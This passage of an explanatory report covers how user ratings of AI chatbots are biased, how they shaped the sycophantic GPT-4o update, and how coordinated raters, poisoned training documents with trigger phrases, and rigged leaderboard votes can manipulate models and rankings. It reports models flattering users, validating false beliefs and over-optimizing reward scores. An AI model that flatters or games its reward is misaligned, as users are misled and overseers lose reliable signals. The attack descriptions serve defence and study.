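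*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tested such corrections for AI systems in a simulation. The two Cisco researchers took thousands of AI answers that GPT-4 had already scored, about 62% of them as good, and sorted them by topic. They hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the answers. In one version, only the topic affected whether a user responded. In another, dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, depending on the topic.

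| Method | Error if only topic matters | Error if opinion matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 2.5 points | 36 points |
| Weighting by probability of responding | 0.2 points | 25 points |
| Weighting by topic | 0.8 points | 26 points |
| Topic model with assumed response rates | 12.5 points | 8 points |

The two kinds of weighting did almost equally well because Morandi and Viswanathan estimated the probabilities topic by topic. Both methods were very accurate when their assumption held but poor otherwise. The last method adds a rough assumption that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to. This greatly improved the estimate when users' opinions affected whether they responded, though the uncertainty range was 38% to 72%. When opinions had no such effect, the assumption caused most of the error.

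Operators cannot determine the ratio between these response rates from the feedback alone, although Morandi and Viswanathan believe that any feedback channel lets them determine the rates themselves. In the running example, there are 0.86 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, yet dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones. To calculate the second number from the first, the operator would have to know how many users are dissatisfied, which is what the ratings were supposed to measure.

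If the operator does learn from another source how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to respond as satisfied ones, the operator can correct the result by multiplying the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down by that number. In the example, 56/48 × 2 is about 2.33, or 70 satisfied users for every 30 dissatisfied. An operator who can only guess the number can still report a range. If dissatisfied users are between one and three times as likely to respond, true approval is between 54% and 78%.

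Weighted results often come with a misleading measure of accuracy. The usual measure, statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size, accounts for the extra noise from unequal weights but ignores any remaining bias, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains. Kish's measure gave the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers an effective sample size of about 170,000, whereas Meng's gave less than 10.

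### Asking a random subset of users

An operator can also choose users at random and ask them directly, so answers need not come only from people who felt strongly enough to look for a button. Suppose the assistant asks 10,000 random users whether they are satisfied, and 27% of the satisfied and 37% of the dissatisfied answer. The 3,000 answers show 63% approval, when the true figure is 70%. This estimate is still 7 points too low, but it is as accurate as one from a random sample of 43 people. The 104,000 volunteered ratings are equivalent to a random sample only a fifth that size.

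Only the choice of whom to ask is random here. The political scientist Michael Bailey (2024), in *Contemporary Polling and Nonignorable Nonresponse*, therefore calls the equivalent in polling "random contact" instead of random sampling. The estimate is right only if those who ignore the question have the same opinions as those who answer it. A high response rate makes a mistake about this less costly, so a short question that most people answer is better than a long form that few complete. (Panels drawn by lot go further by recruiting people in advance.)

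Randomisation can also show whether people's opinions affect whether they respond. In *Randomized Response Instruments* (2024), Bailey recommends randomly varying something that changes whether people respond but not what they answer. For example, the operator could show a second group of 10,000 users a much less noticeable version of the question. Only 5% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied users might answer it.

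| | Less noticeable question | More noticeable question |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 350 | 1,890 |
| Dissatisfied | 300 | 1,110 |
| Approval | 53.8% | 63.0% |

If opinion had no effect on response, approval would be about the same in both groups, so the 9-point gap shows that it does have an effect. The more noticeable question brought in about 1,540 extra satisfied users and 810 extra dissatisfied ones, so 66% of the additional people are satisfied. Reluctant users are evidently more likely to be satisfied than eager ones, and those who answered neither version are probably more likely still. In this example 73% of them are satisfied, but the operator would need a statistical model to estimate that figure, which requires further assumptions.

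This design fails if the way of asking changes the answers people give. A pop-up that covers the screen will get more responses, but some will come from people it has annoyed. The design also fails if the variation has too little effect on whether people respond. The survey in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) randomly varied its title, the order of its questions, an advance postcard and the visibility of a cash incentive. None of this clearly changed whether people responded, so the researchers corrected the bias with data from repeated attempts to reach people who had not answered. A chatbot operator could similarly ask some nonrespondents again a week later.

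An operator can correct for non-response without irritating users by asking everyone all the time. A random survey can measure how much more likely dissatisfied users are to volunteer a rating, and the operator can apply that ratio to the ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings until the next survey. Chooi did something similar with elections, using the bias in 2016 to correct state-level estimates of Trump's vote in 2024. The typical error fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias was about the same in both years. There is less reason to expect a stable bias when a chatbot's personality changes several times in two months, so the operator would have to repeat the random survey after major updates.

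### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

An operator can also use software to estimate satisfaction from behaviour, such as whether users rephrase a question, thank the assistant or leave. This assumes that the behaviour means the same thing for everyone and that the software interprets it correctly.

In Nam and colleagues' study of Google's developers, software found a positive or negative tone in more than 13 times as many turns as had a thumbs rating. In a sample they checked, the software's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of cases. The method reduces the problem of missing feedback but doesn't remove it, because most turns were neutral and a third of conversations had only one message from the user, which left no later message to judge.

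Human readers are also a doubtful standard because they may misjudge how the user felt. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three people read conversations with an assistant that guides users through practical tasks and guessed each user's rating. They agreed well with each other (κ = 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly with the users (κ = 0.22). None of 39 features of the conversations, such as the number of turns, was strongly related to users' ratings. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, human readers barely agreed with each other about the quality of an interaction (κ = 0.13).

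A single signal can also have opposite meanings. A long conversation may show that the user is enjoying it, but at Google, conversations with a negative tone were the longest, lasting about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that chatbots trained to keep conversations going produced more controversial or unfriendly messages, possibly because these provoke a reply.

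Behaviour is more useful when combined with direct questions. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found that viewers' behaviour correlated strongly with their questionnaire answers but could not by itself show how satisfied they were in absolute terms. The researchers therefore used the questionnaires to train their system.

A chatbot operator can do the same with a random survey. Suppose that, among users who answered it, the software labels 80% of satisfied users as satisfied, but also 30% of dissatisfied users. If 70% of all users are satisfied, the software will label 65% as satisfied. Because the operator knows both rates from the survey, it can calculate the true share: (0.65 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.70. This correction assumes that the software makes errors at the same rates for users who ignored the survey. That is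 uncertain, because people who don't answer surveys may also write shorter messages, which give the software less information.

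## Checking what volunteered ratings teach a model

An operator who corrected perfectly for non-response would know how many users liked each answer. Training a model on those counts could still make it worse, even if no one campaigned to skew the ratings, because people sometimes like answers that mislead them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a combined score from several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

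An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. A user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose two separate changes each move 20% of the weight from the main signal to thumbs. With either change alone, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The switch comes when thumbs carry a third of the weight, and a developer who tests the changes one at a time never reaches that point. (OpenAI's account gives no actual weights and calls its explanation an early assessment.)

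The tests before release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Staff had discussed that risk for some time but did not ask the hands-on testers to look for it. Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the good A/B results more weight than these concerns.

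The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

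Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* blames OpenAI for giving user satisfaction more weight, and notes a *Financial Times* report from earlier that month that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Neither fact shows whether raters liked flattery more than other users do, or whether most users liked it at first. Weighting the raters better would help only if their preferences differed from those of other users. OpenAI leaned towards the second explanation in its first statement, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

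OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to test for sycophancy before each release. It also said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, would block a launch even if the A/B results were good. The company would let volunteers try some versions early and would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It has since announced several small style changes without saying how much weight the ratings carry, so outsiders can't check whether it has changed the weighting that went wrong.

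### Approval for conversations that people may regret

*Who's in Charge?*, which Anthropic published with academic co-authors in January 2026, suggests that the problem goes beyond one flawed update. Claude Opus 4.5 read about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude and judged whether each could disempower the user. A conversation counted if it could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's neighbours are spying on them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write a break-up message that the user sends word for word.

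About 1 in 1,300 conversations showed severe potential for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments, and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Milder forms were far more common.

To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers applied the same test to a separate set of 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of the whole set a thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, in all three categories. The difference can be at most about 20 points, but training on these ratings would still reward the conversations the researchers worry about. The pattern was the same across subjects, so popular topics don't explain it.

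Approval fell well below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments in ways that went against their own values. Part of that drop comes from how the cases were identified, because the software often recognised them by the user's expressions of regret. Users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average. Users can give a thumbs-down only for harm they notice soon enough to go back and rate the conversation.

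As Anthropic cautions, raters select themselves, and the study has no ratings of other answers Claude could have given. People who look for validation may be generous raters who would have liked a more careful answer too.

The approval rate also rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users grew. An operator who watched only the approval rate, which rose in seven of those ten months, would have missed that growth. One of several possible explanations is that as the model makes fewer plain mistakes, people have less to complain about, and personal conversations make up more of what they rate.

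Anthropic also tested a reward model it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers picked answers by the reward model's score. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model was therefore safer than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

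Some of the reward model's choices are easy to defend, and many people would agree with the one in this example. A tired user who has not eaten and has a report due asks Claude to "just decide for me". The reward model gave 0.84 to an answer that told the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to similar advice that handed the decision back. According to the study, the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, so ratings that conflict with the researchers' views are not always wrong.

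In a later analysis, Anthropic found sycophantic replies in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It then wrote artificial training conversations based on situations where Claude had given such replies. When giving relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs

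*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers. Smaller models learned to predict user actions, such as pressing thumbs-up or writing again within ten minutes. In a small study, the thumbs-up predictor largely agreed with the main reward model about which versions were better, so it looked like a cheap substitute for annotators.

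The thumbs-up predictor was unsuitable for direct training. Users often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor favoured flattery. Han and colleagues, also at Meta, had earlier found that hearts clustered around goodbyes. Users also tend to skip the button when the character asks a clarifying question and press it once they get a full answer, so the predictor scored long answers above useful questions. It also gave too much weight to whether the user had seemed happy before the answer.

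The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied by use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose that 90 of 100 ratings for role-play are thumbs-up, but only 50 of 100 for images. A predictor that only recognises the use, and always scores role-play higher, will rank a random thumbs-up above a random thumbs-down 74% of the time, counting ties as half. It would look like a decent reward model even though it ignores the quality of the answers. A chatbot trained on its scores could raise them by sounding more romantic.

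Meta therefore used the predictors in a more limited way, to select training examples. A model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward models rank them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The chatbot then learns to imitate answers that a model has already written, which limits how far training can optimize for the score.

Version 12 was optimized too far for a score. Before each release, Meta calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's answer above the old one's. Successful versions typically had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from the public but only 43.7% on conversations from staff and contractors, so it was worse than its predecessor on the second measure. In a seven-day A/B test, people used the characters about as regularly as before (+0.05%), but those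 who used them did so 2.9% less. Version 11 had raised the same two measures by 4.5% and 18.2%.

Meta now keeps the win rate below 65% and aims for 60%, and the next three versions did well again. The limit is based on one failure among eight public releases, so another product would need its own limit. The gap between the two win rates is probably a more useful warning sign because it doesn't depend on a fixed number. The paper doesn't establish that the thumbs predictors caused the failure, since annotators' comparisons supplied most of the reward.

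A larger concern is that Meta measures success by how much people use the characters, so a version that flattered people into longer chats would look like an improvement.

### Audiences with different politics

Ratings can also shift a model's politics if its users lean one way. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) starts with an experiment involving 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

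To find out what such audiences would teach a model, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on feedback from invented users. Democrats made up 90% of the users for one copy and 10% for the other, and the rest were Republicans. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight answers. An invented user approved the answer with the most support in their party, according to real polls, and rejected the one with the least. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties strongly disagree.

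On average over five runs, the two copies gave different answers to 12% of the questions for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the differences were in the direction of the feedback. When the researchers left a whole subject, such as economic policy, out of training, the Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of the questions about it. The effect carried over less consistently in the other two models. Even so, an operator who discards ratings on one sensitive subject can't assume that training on the remaining ratings will leave the model's answers on that subject unchanged.

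Real products probably drift much less. Few have an audience split 90 to 10, which the researchers chose as a stress test. Their invented users also vote as a block. Every invented Democrat approves the answer most popular among Democrats, even if only 55% of Democrats favour it. With gentler training, the Qwen and Mistral copies differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, because the researchers never trained two copies on the same audience for comparison.

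Törnberg and colleagues also tried replacing part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population.

| Share of feedback from the general population | Questions with different answers |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| All | 3.8% |

These figures come from a single run of a very small model, but the decline is steep and happens at every step. More feedback from the same audience instead increased disagreement, from 20.6% with 10 invented users per question to 32.9% with 50, although nobody's opinions had become more extreme.

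Differences between models could then affect who uses them. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew when users cared enough about political fit and models learned enough from their own users. This happened under some plausible settings but not others. Nobody has yet tested whether people would notice the differences this kind of training creates and switch models because of them.

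Pooling is harder for a company than for a researcher with poll data. A company can't pool ratings from people who use a competitor's product unless the two companies share data or both use a common reference set. Someone also has to decide which population the pool should represent. American voters are an odd choice for a chatbot with users in every country.

### What users notice and model judges miss

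In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give a good reason against solving these problems by replacing user feedback with AI judgments. They planted small errors in strong answers to 500 difficult prompts, such as changing a command that deletes inactive accounts into one that deletes every account. They then had a larger and a smaller model try to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback that explained how to fix them. They repeated the test with 1,000 complaints that users had written in real conversations.

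| | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A stronger model then compared the two revisions of each answer. For the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge picked that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, and it often favoured changes of style over changes of substance. In a further test, a model was less accurate as a judge on errors it could not fix without help (72%) than on errors it could (88%), which may explain these results. Liu and colleagues, who had found such feedback a poor training signal, also relied on an automated scorer, so they may have missed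 some of its value.

The results for planted errors are more reliable than those for real complaints, where a human annotator often disagreed with the software about whether a revision had solved the problem (κ = 0.24). The software also checked whether the revision dealt with the user's complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. Models in the study revised answers one at a time, and no model was trained on the feedback.

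Most of this feedback was also much more detailed than a click. The closest equivalent to a thumbs-down was a message saying only that the answer was wrong. In the subset tested, it modestly raised the share of planted errors fixed, from 86% to 90% for the larger model and from 49% to 60% for the smaller one. Every complaint in this experiment was justified, whereas some people using a real product press thumbs-down because the model rightly refused their request.

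The case for keeping complaints is still strong. Someone can check a report that a command deletes the wrong accounts, whereas a thumbs-up for a comforting answer shows little more than that the user liked it at the time. OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o failure that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. An operator can use complaints to find errors without making approval the goal of training.

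### Checks before ratings enter training

As an easy first check, the operator can train a second predictor that sees only the topic and the earlier messages, not the answers being rated. If it predicts ratings almost as well as the full reward model, as in the role-play example, the model mostly learns from the ratings to recognise a topic or a mood.

The operator can then compare liked and disliked answers for length, emojis, farewells and agreement with the user, separately for each use and for early and late messages. Meta does something similar with style, and also caps each character at 3% of the conversations it selects. The operator also needs to check the prompts. When Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model, the chatbot still increased its emoji use from 0.2 to 0.48 per answer during training, because it copied the style of earlier messages.

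Written complaints deserve separate treatment. Many concern only one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model pick out complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, and it picked 48%. A human reviewer agreed with most of its decisions. For the complaints it picks, the operator should run the code or look up the fact to check whether the new answer fixes the fault, rather than ask a model which answer it prefers.

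Next, the reward model should be tested on pairs of answers where people know which one is better, such as an honest assessment and a flattering one, or a clarifying question and a confident guess. Several people should agree on each pair. When Meta tested a reward model on pairs labelled by one annotator, training seemed to have no effect, with accuracy at 59.0% before and after. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

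If some groups of users may be overrepresented among the raters, the operator can train small copies of the model on ratings from different groups, such as new and long-standing users, and compare their answers. Comparing two copies trained on ratings from the same group will show how much of the difference is due to chance. For personal advice, the operator can also ask a random sample of users to rate it again a week later, when they know how it turned out. If many have changed their minds, the original ratings are a poor guide for that kind of conversation.

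The last check is to train the complete update twice, once with the ratings and once without, and compare the two versions on tests that don't use ratings. OpenAI tested its changes separately, and the trouble appeared when it combined them. If the version with ratings wins the A/B test but flatters users more, the ratings should stay out of training until someone can explain why.

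## Estimating how many coordinated people can change a model or ranking

When a group agreed to press thumbs-down on the imaginary assistant, how far approval fell depended on the group's share of the ratings, so it fell less when more other users gave ratings.

A model trained on ratings learns from each one what to write in similar conversations, so a million ratings of recipes may do little to offset two hundred ratings of answers about one company's stock. An operator therefore needs to know whether a group can be large enough to change the model even when it is a tiny fraction of all raters.

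Two incidents show that people do try to manipulate AI systems through user input. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned partly from Twitter users, began posting racist and abusive messages within hours of its launch in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day and blamed a coordinated attack, although some of the worst messages only repeated what users had told Tay to say. People have also planted false or offensive translations in Google Translate through its feature for suggesting corrections. Operators can't learn from either incident how many people such an attack needs, so estimates have to come from experiments.

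### Two hundred ratings from one user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what one ordinary user could do with only messages and ratings. The researchers assumed that this user can get the model to produce a false statement some of the time and a true one the rest of the time, and approve only the false one, but can't write the model's answers or edit its training data. They mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, directly on the mixture, without a separate reward model.

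| What the hostile ratings promoted | Hostile ratings | Ordinary ratings | Result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about an invented animal, multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | chosen in 51% to 65% of tests (5% before) |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | chosen in 81% (34% before) |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 100 | 10,000 | chosen in 73% (34% before) |
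| Insecure computer code, open-ended | 200 | 1,800 | written in 60% of solutions |

The range in the top row comes from two versions of the attack. In both, the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who ran only that kind of test would have missed the attack. Two hundred ratings is about as many as the 372 Google developers in Nam's study gave their coding assistant in nine weeks. On a channel that gets so few ratings, one persistent person could submit as many as everyone else combined.

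The two rows on financial news are the most relevant to how the share and number of hostile users matter. The hostile share fell from 10% to 1%, but the result for the false news fell by only eight points. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile ratings all push the model in the same direction, while most ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. If that is right, lowering the hostile share should reduce the effect more on a subject that thousands of honest users also rate, but the experiments did not test this.

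The multiple-choice results make the attack look stronger than it was, because a model choosing between two statements needs only a slight preference for the false one to pick it. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the markets, the model gave its original answers, even after training on 5,000 ratings of which 40% were hostile. In a preliminary run where half of 10,000 ratings were hostile, a share no campaign is likely to reach on a large chatbot, the false claim appeared in 16% of open-ended answers.

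Insecure code was the exception. The model could already write code that skips a security check, and the ratings only made it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues conclude that strengthening an existing behavior is easier than teaching a new fact. Flattery and political slant are also existing behaviors, so they may be easier to strengthen than facts about invented animals are to teach, though the study did not test this.

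The models were also small. Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, which the researchers used as a check, each have about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial models. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of attempts, so the attack's first step works on a much stronger model, but the researchers could not then train GPT-5 on the ratings. With another common training method, the false option appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but 11% is much closer to the original 5% than to 65%.

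The experiments also couldn't test the filters that companies apply before training. A design like Meta's, which gives predicted hearts only a low weight, would probably weaken the attack further. The experiments show that a few hundred ratings can be enough to change an unprotected system, but not how many it would take to change ChatGPT or Claude.

### Why more ordinary data may not help

Absolute numbers also mattered when attackers planted documents in a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on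 over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents amounted to only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

The number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned a finished model, which is closer to what happens with user feedback. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase was present.

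An attacker who plants documents has two advantages over one who rates answers. The attacker writes the text, whereas a rater can only approve what the model produces. Hardly anyone else uses the trigger phrase, so no ordinary text teaches the model the opposite. Changing what a chatbot tells everyone about a popular subject is harder. In one of the experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect, so a rating campaign's influence may also fade after it stops, though continued rating could renew it.

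Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out mathematically when a small share is enough. They had gig workers in mind, who might coordinate to get fairer treatment from a platform, but the mathematics is the same for a hostile group. The platform trains a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. Each member of the group adds the same mark to their data, such as an unusual phrase in a résumé, and attaches the label the group wants, such as "qualified". The group succeeds if the classifier later gives that label to items with the mark. For a classifier that always picks the most common label in its data,

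S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

- S(α) is the group's success rate, the share of marked items that get the label it wants.
- α is the group's share of everyone whose data the platform uses, so (1 − α)/α is the number of other people per member.
- ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark.
- Δ is the largest gap, among ordinary items with the mark, between how often the most common label occurs and how often the wanted one does. It runs from 0 to 1.

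The classifier follows the majority. The group therefore wins on a marked item once its own examples outnumber the lead that a rival label has in everyone else's data. If the mark is rare, there is little to outvote. Setting Δ to 1, the worst case for the group, gives the simpler formula in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions change what they predict. It also gives the share that guarantees a success rate of 90%:

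| Ordinary data that carries the mark | Share the group needs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |

In every row, the group supplies ten times as many marked examples as everyone else together. The total amount of data cancels out. The result depends on how much the group contributes relative to the ordinary data on the same thing, which fits both the planted documents and the MIT ratings. When nobody else uses the mark, ξ is zero and the formula guarantees success to a group of any size. With real models, a group can still contribute too little to succeed, as the failure with 100 documents showed.

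The formula gives a minimum level of success, so smaller groups may succeed too. It holds for a perfect classifier; Hardt and colleagues had to correct their analysis of imperfect ones in 2024. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan derived a tighter minimum for the perfect case and found that the guaranteed success rises in steps when the number of possible marked items is finite. This is because the group has no effect on each kind of marked item until it crosses that item's threshold. So if an operator tries 50 hostile ratings and sees no effect, 200 might still have one.

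In an experiment with almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés and over 2,000 training runs, Hardt and colleagues found that a coordinated group needed to alter fewer than 100 résumés for near-perfect success. When members could change the text but not the labels, they needed to alter a few hundred. Raters are in the easier position because their thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the label, and they choose it freely.

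A group's absolute size also helps it, because members can pool their data to work out which strategy will succeed, and each additional member improves the estimate. Gauthier and colleagues therefore expect larger platforms to be more vulnerable, since the same percentage of users is a larger group.

Rival campaigns complicate all these estimates, and an operator can't count on them to cancel out. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone dropped to nearly 25% when another group acted on the same system. In other cases the groups helped each other unintentionally. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees to several groups that know only part of each other's plans.

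### Votes that move a ranking

Dilution works on a voting site, but only for models that already have many votes. Arena, whose ranking was called Chatbot Arena in 2025, scores models so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A model with a 10-point lead is expected to win 51.4% of the time. If a model has won 500 of its 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a hundred extra wins raise its score by about 32 points. For a model that has won 25,000 of 50,000, the same hundred wins add less than one point.

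Two studies from January 2025 added simulated rigged votes to about 1.7 million real ones from a leaderboard site, without casting any on the live site. The site hides which models are answering until the visitor has voted, so anyone rigging votes must first identify the target model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), simple software did this from the wording of the answers with more than 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then counted the votes needed to move a model up four places.

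| Starting place | Rigged votes | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 129th, the lowest in the simulation | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The site picks models largely at random, so the attacker has to start about 65 conversations for every chance to vote on the target. Those conversations are much easier to notice than the votes. The researchers estimated that without any defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the recognition software.

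The attacker can waste fewer conversations by also voting when the target doesn't appear. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can lower the score of a rival ranked just above the target. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of such votes can improve a model's ranking. In its idealised simulation, 20,000 rigged votes raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only when the target appeared. A more realistic simulation, with 25 models and hidden names, gave average gains of three to five places.

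Up to 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time hardly reduced the effect. This is less alarming given that the simulation already contained about 1.5 million older votes, and that honest voters mostly confirm the existing order instead of undoing a particular change.

These numbers describe the site when the research was done. Its operators then knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking, and they worked with the researchers on defences such as logins. The site has since collected many more votes, so the rankings of established models are probably harder to manipulate now. New models are still vulnerable because Arena can list one after as few as 1,000 votes.

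### Developers who test more than others

A developer can also climb the ranking with genuine votes. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 took second place on LMArena, behind a Google model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters, and that the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled answers. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

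Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 2 million votes on 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site in one month before the Llama 4 release. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best also benefits from luck. If 27 identical models each got a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

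Arena disputed several of the findings, replying that any developer may test several versions and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and expected that gain to vanish as new votes arrive. This addresses the problem of luck if the new votes do come in, but developers also learn from private testing which version voters like best, and that advantage does not fade. Willison objected that Arena's first reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide all but the best.

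The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it, OpenAI 20.4%, and 41 fully open-source models together 8.9%. Arena answered that open models made up 40.9%. The two figures for open models are close if the first also includes models that anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts private, such as Meta's Llama. Singh and colleagues estimated that these received another 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%.

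More data from Arena can help a developer train a model for the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it does not show how many places a model would gain with human voters. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since many of the critics work at Cohere, which develops competing models, and Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in October 2026.

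The site has accepted some of the criticism. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model that its developer tested privately keeps a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive after release, and Arena publicly lists the models it has retired from voting. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a fixed limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for publication of every score, but the rules include neither. Developers may still test several versions, withdraw them, and receive conversation data from the tests. LMArena had promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, but the 2026 rules refer to sharing portions of the data.

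A lasting advantage of this kind is closer to capture than a burst of rigged votes is, even though every vote behind it is honest. An operator who looks only for fake accounts will miss it.

### Working out the number for one channel

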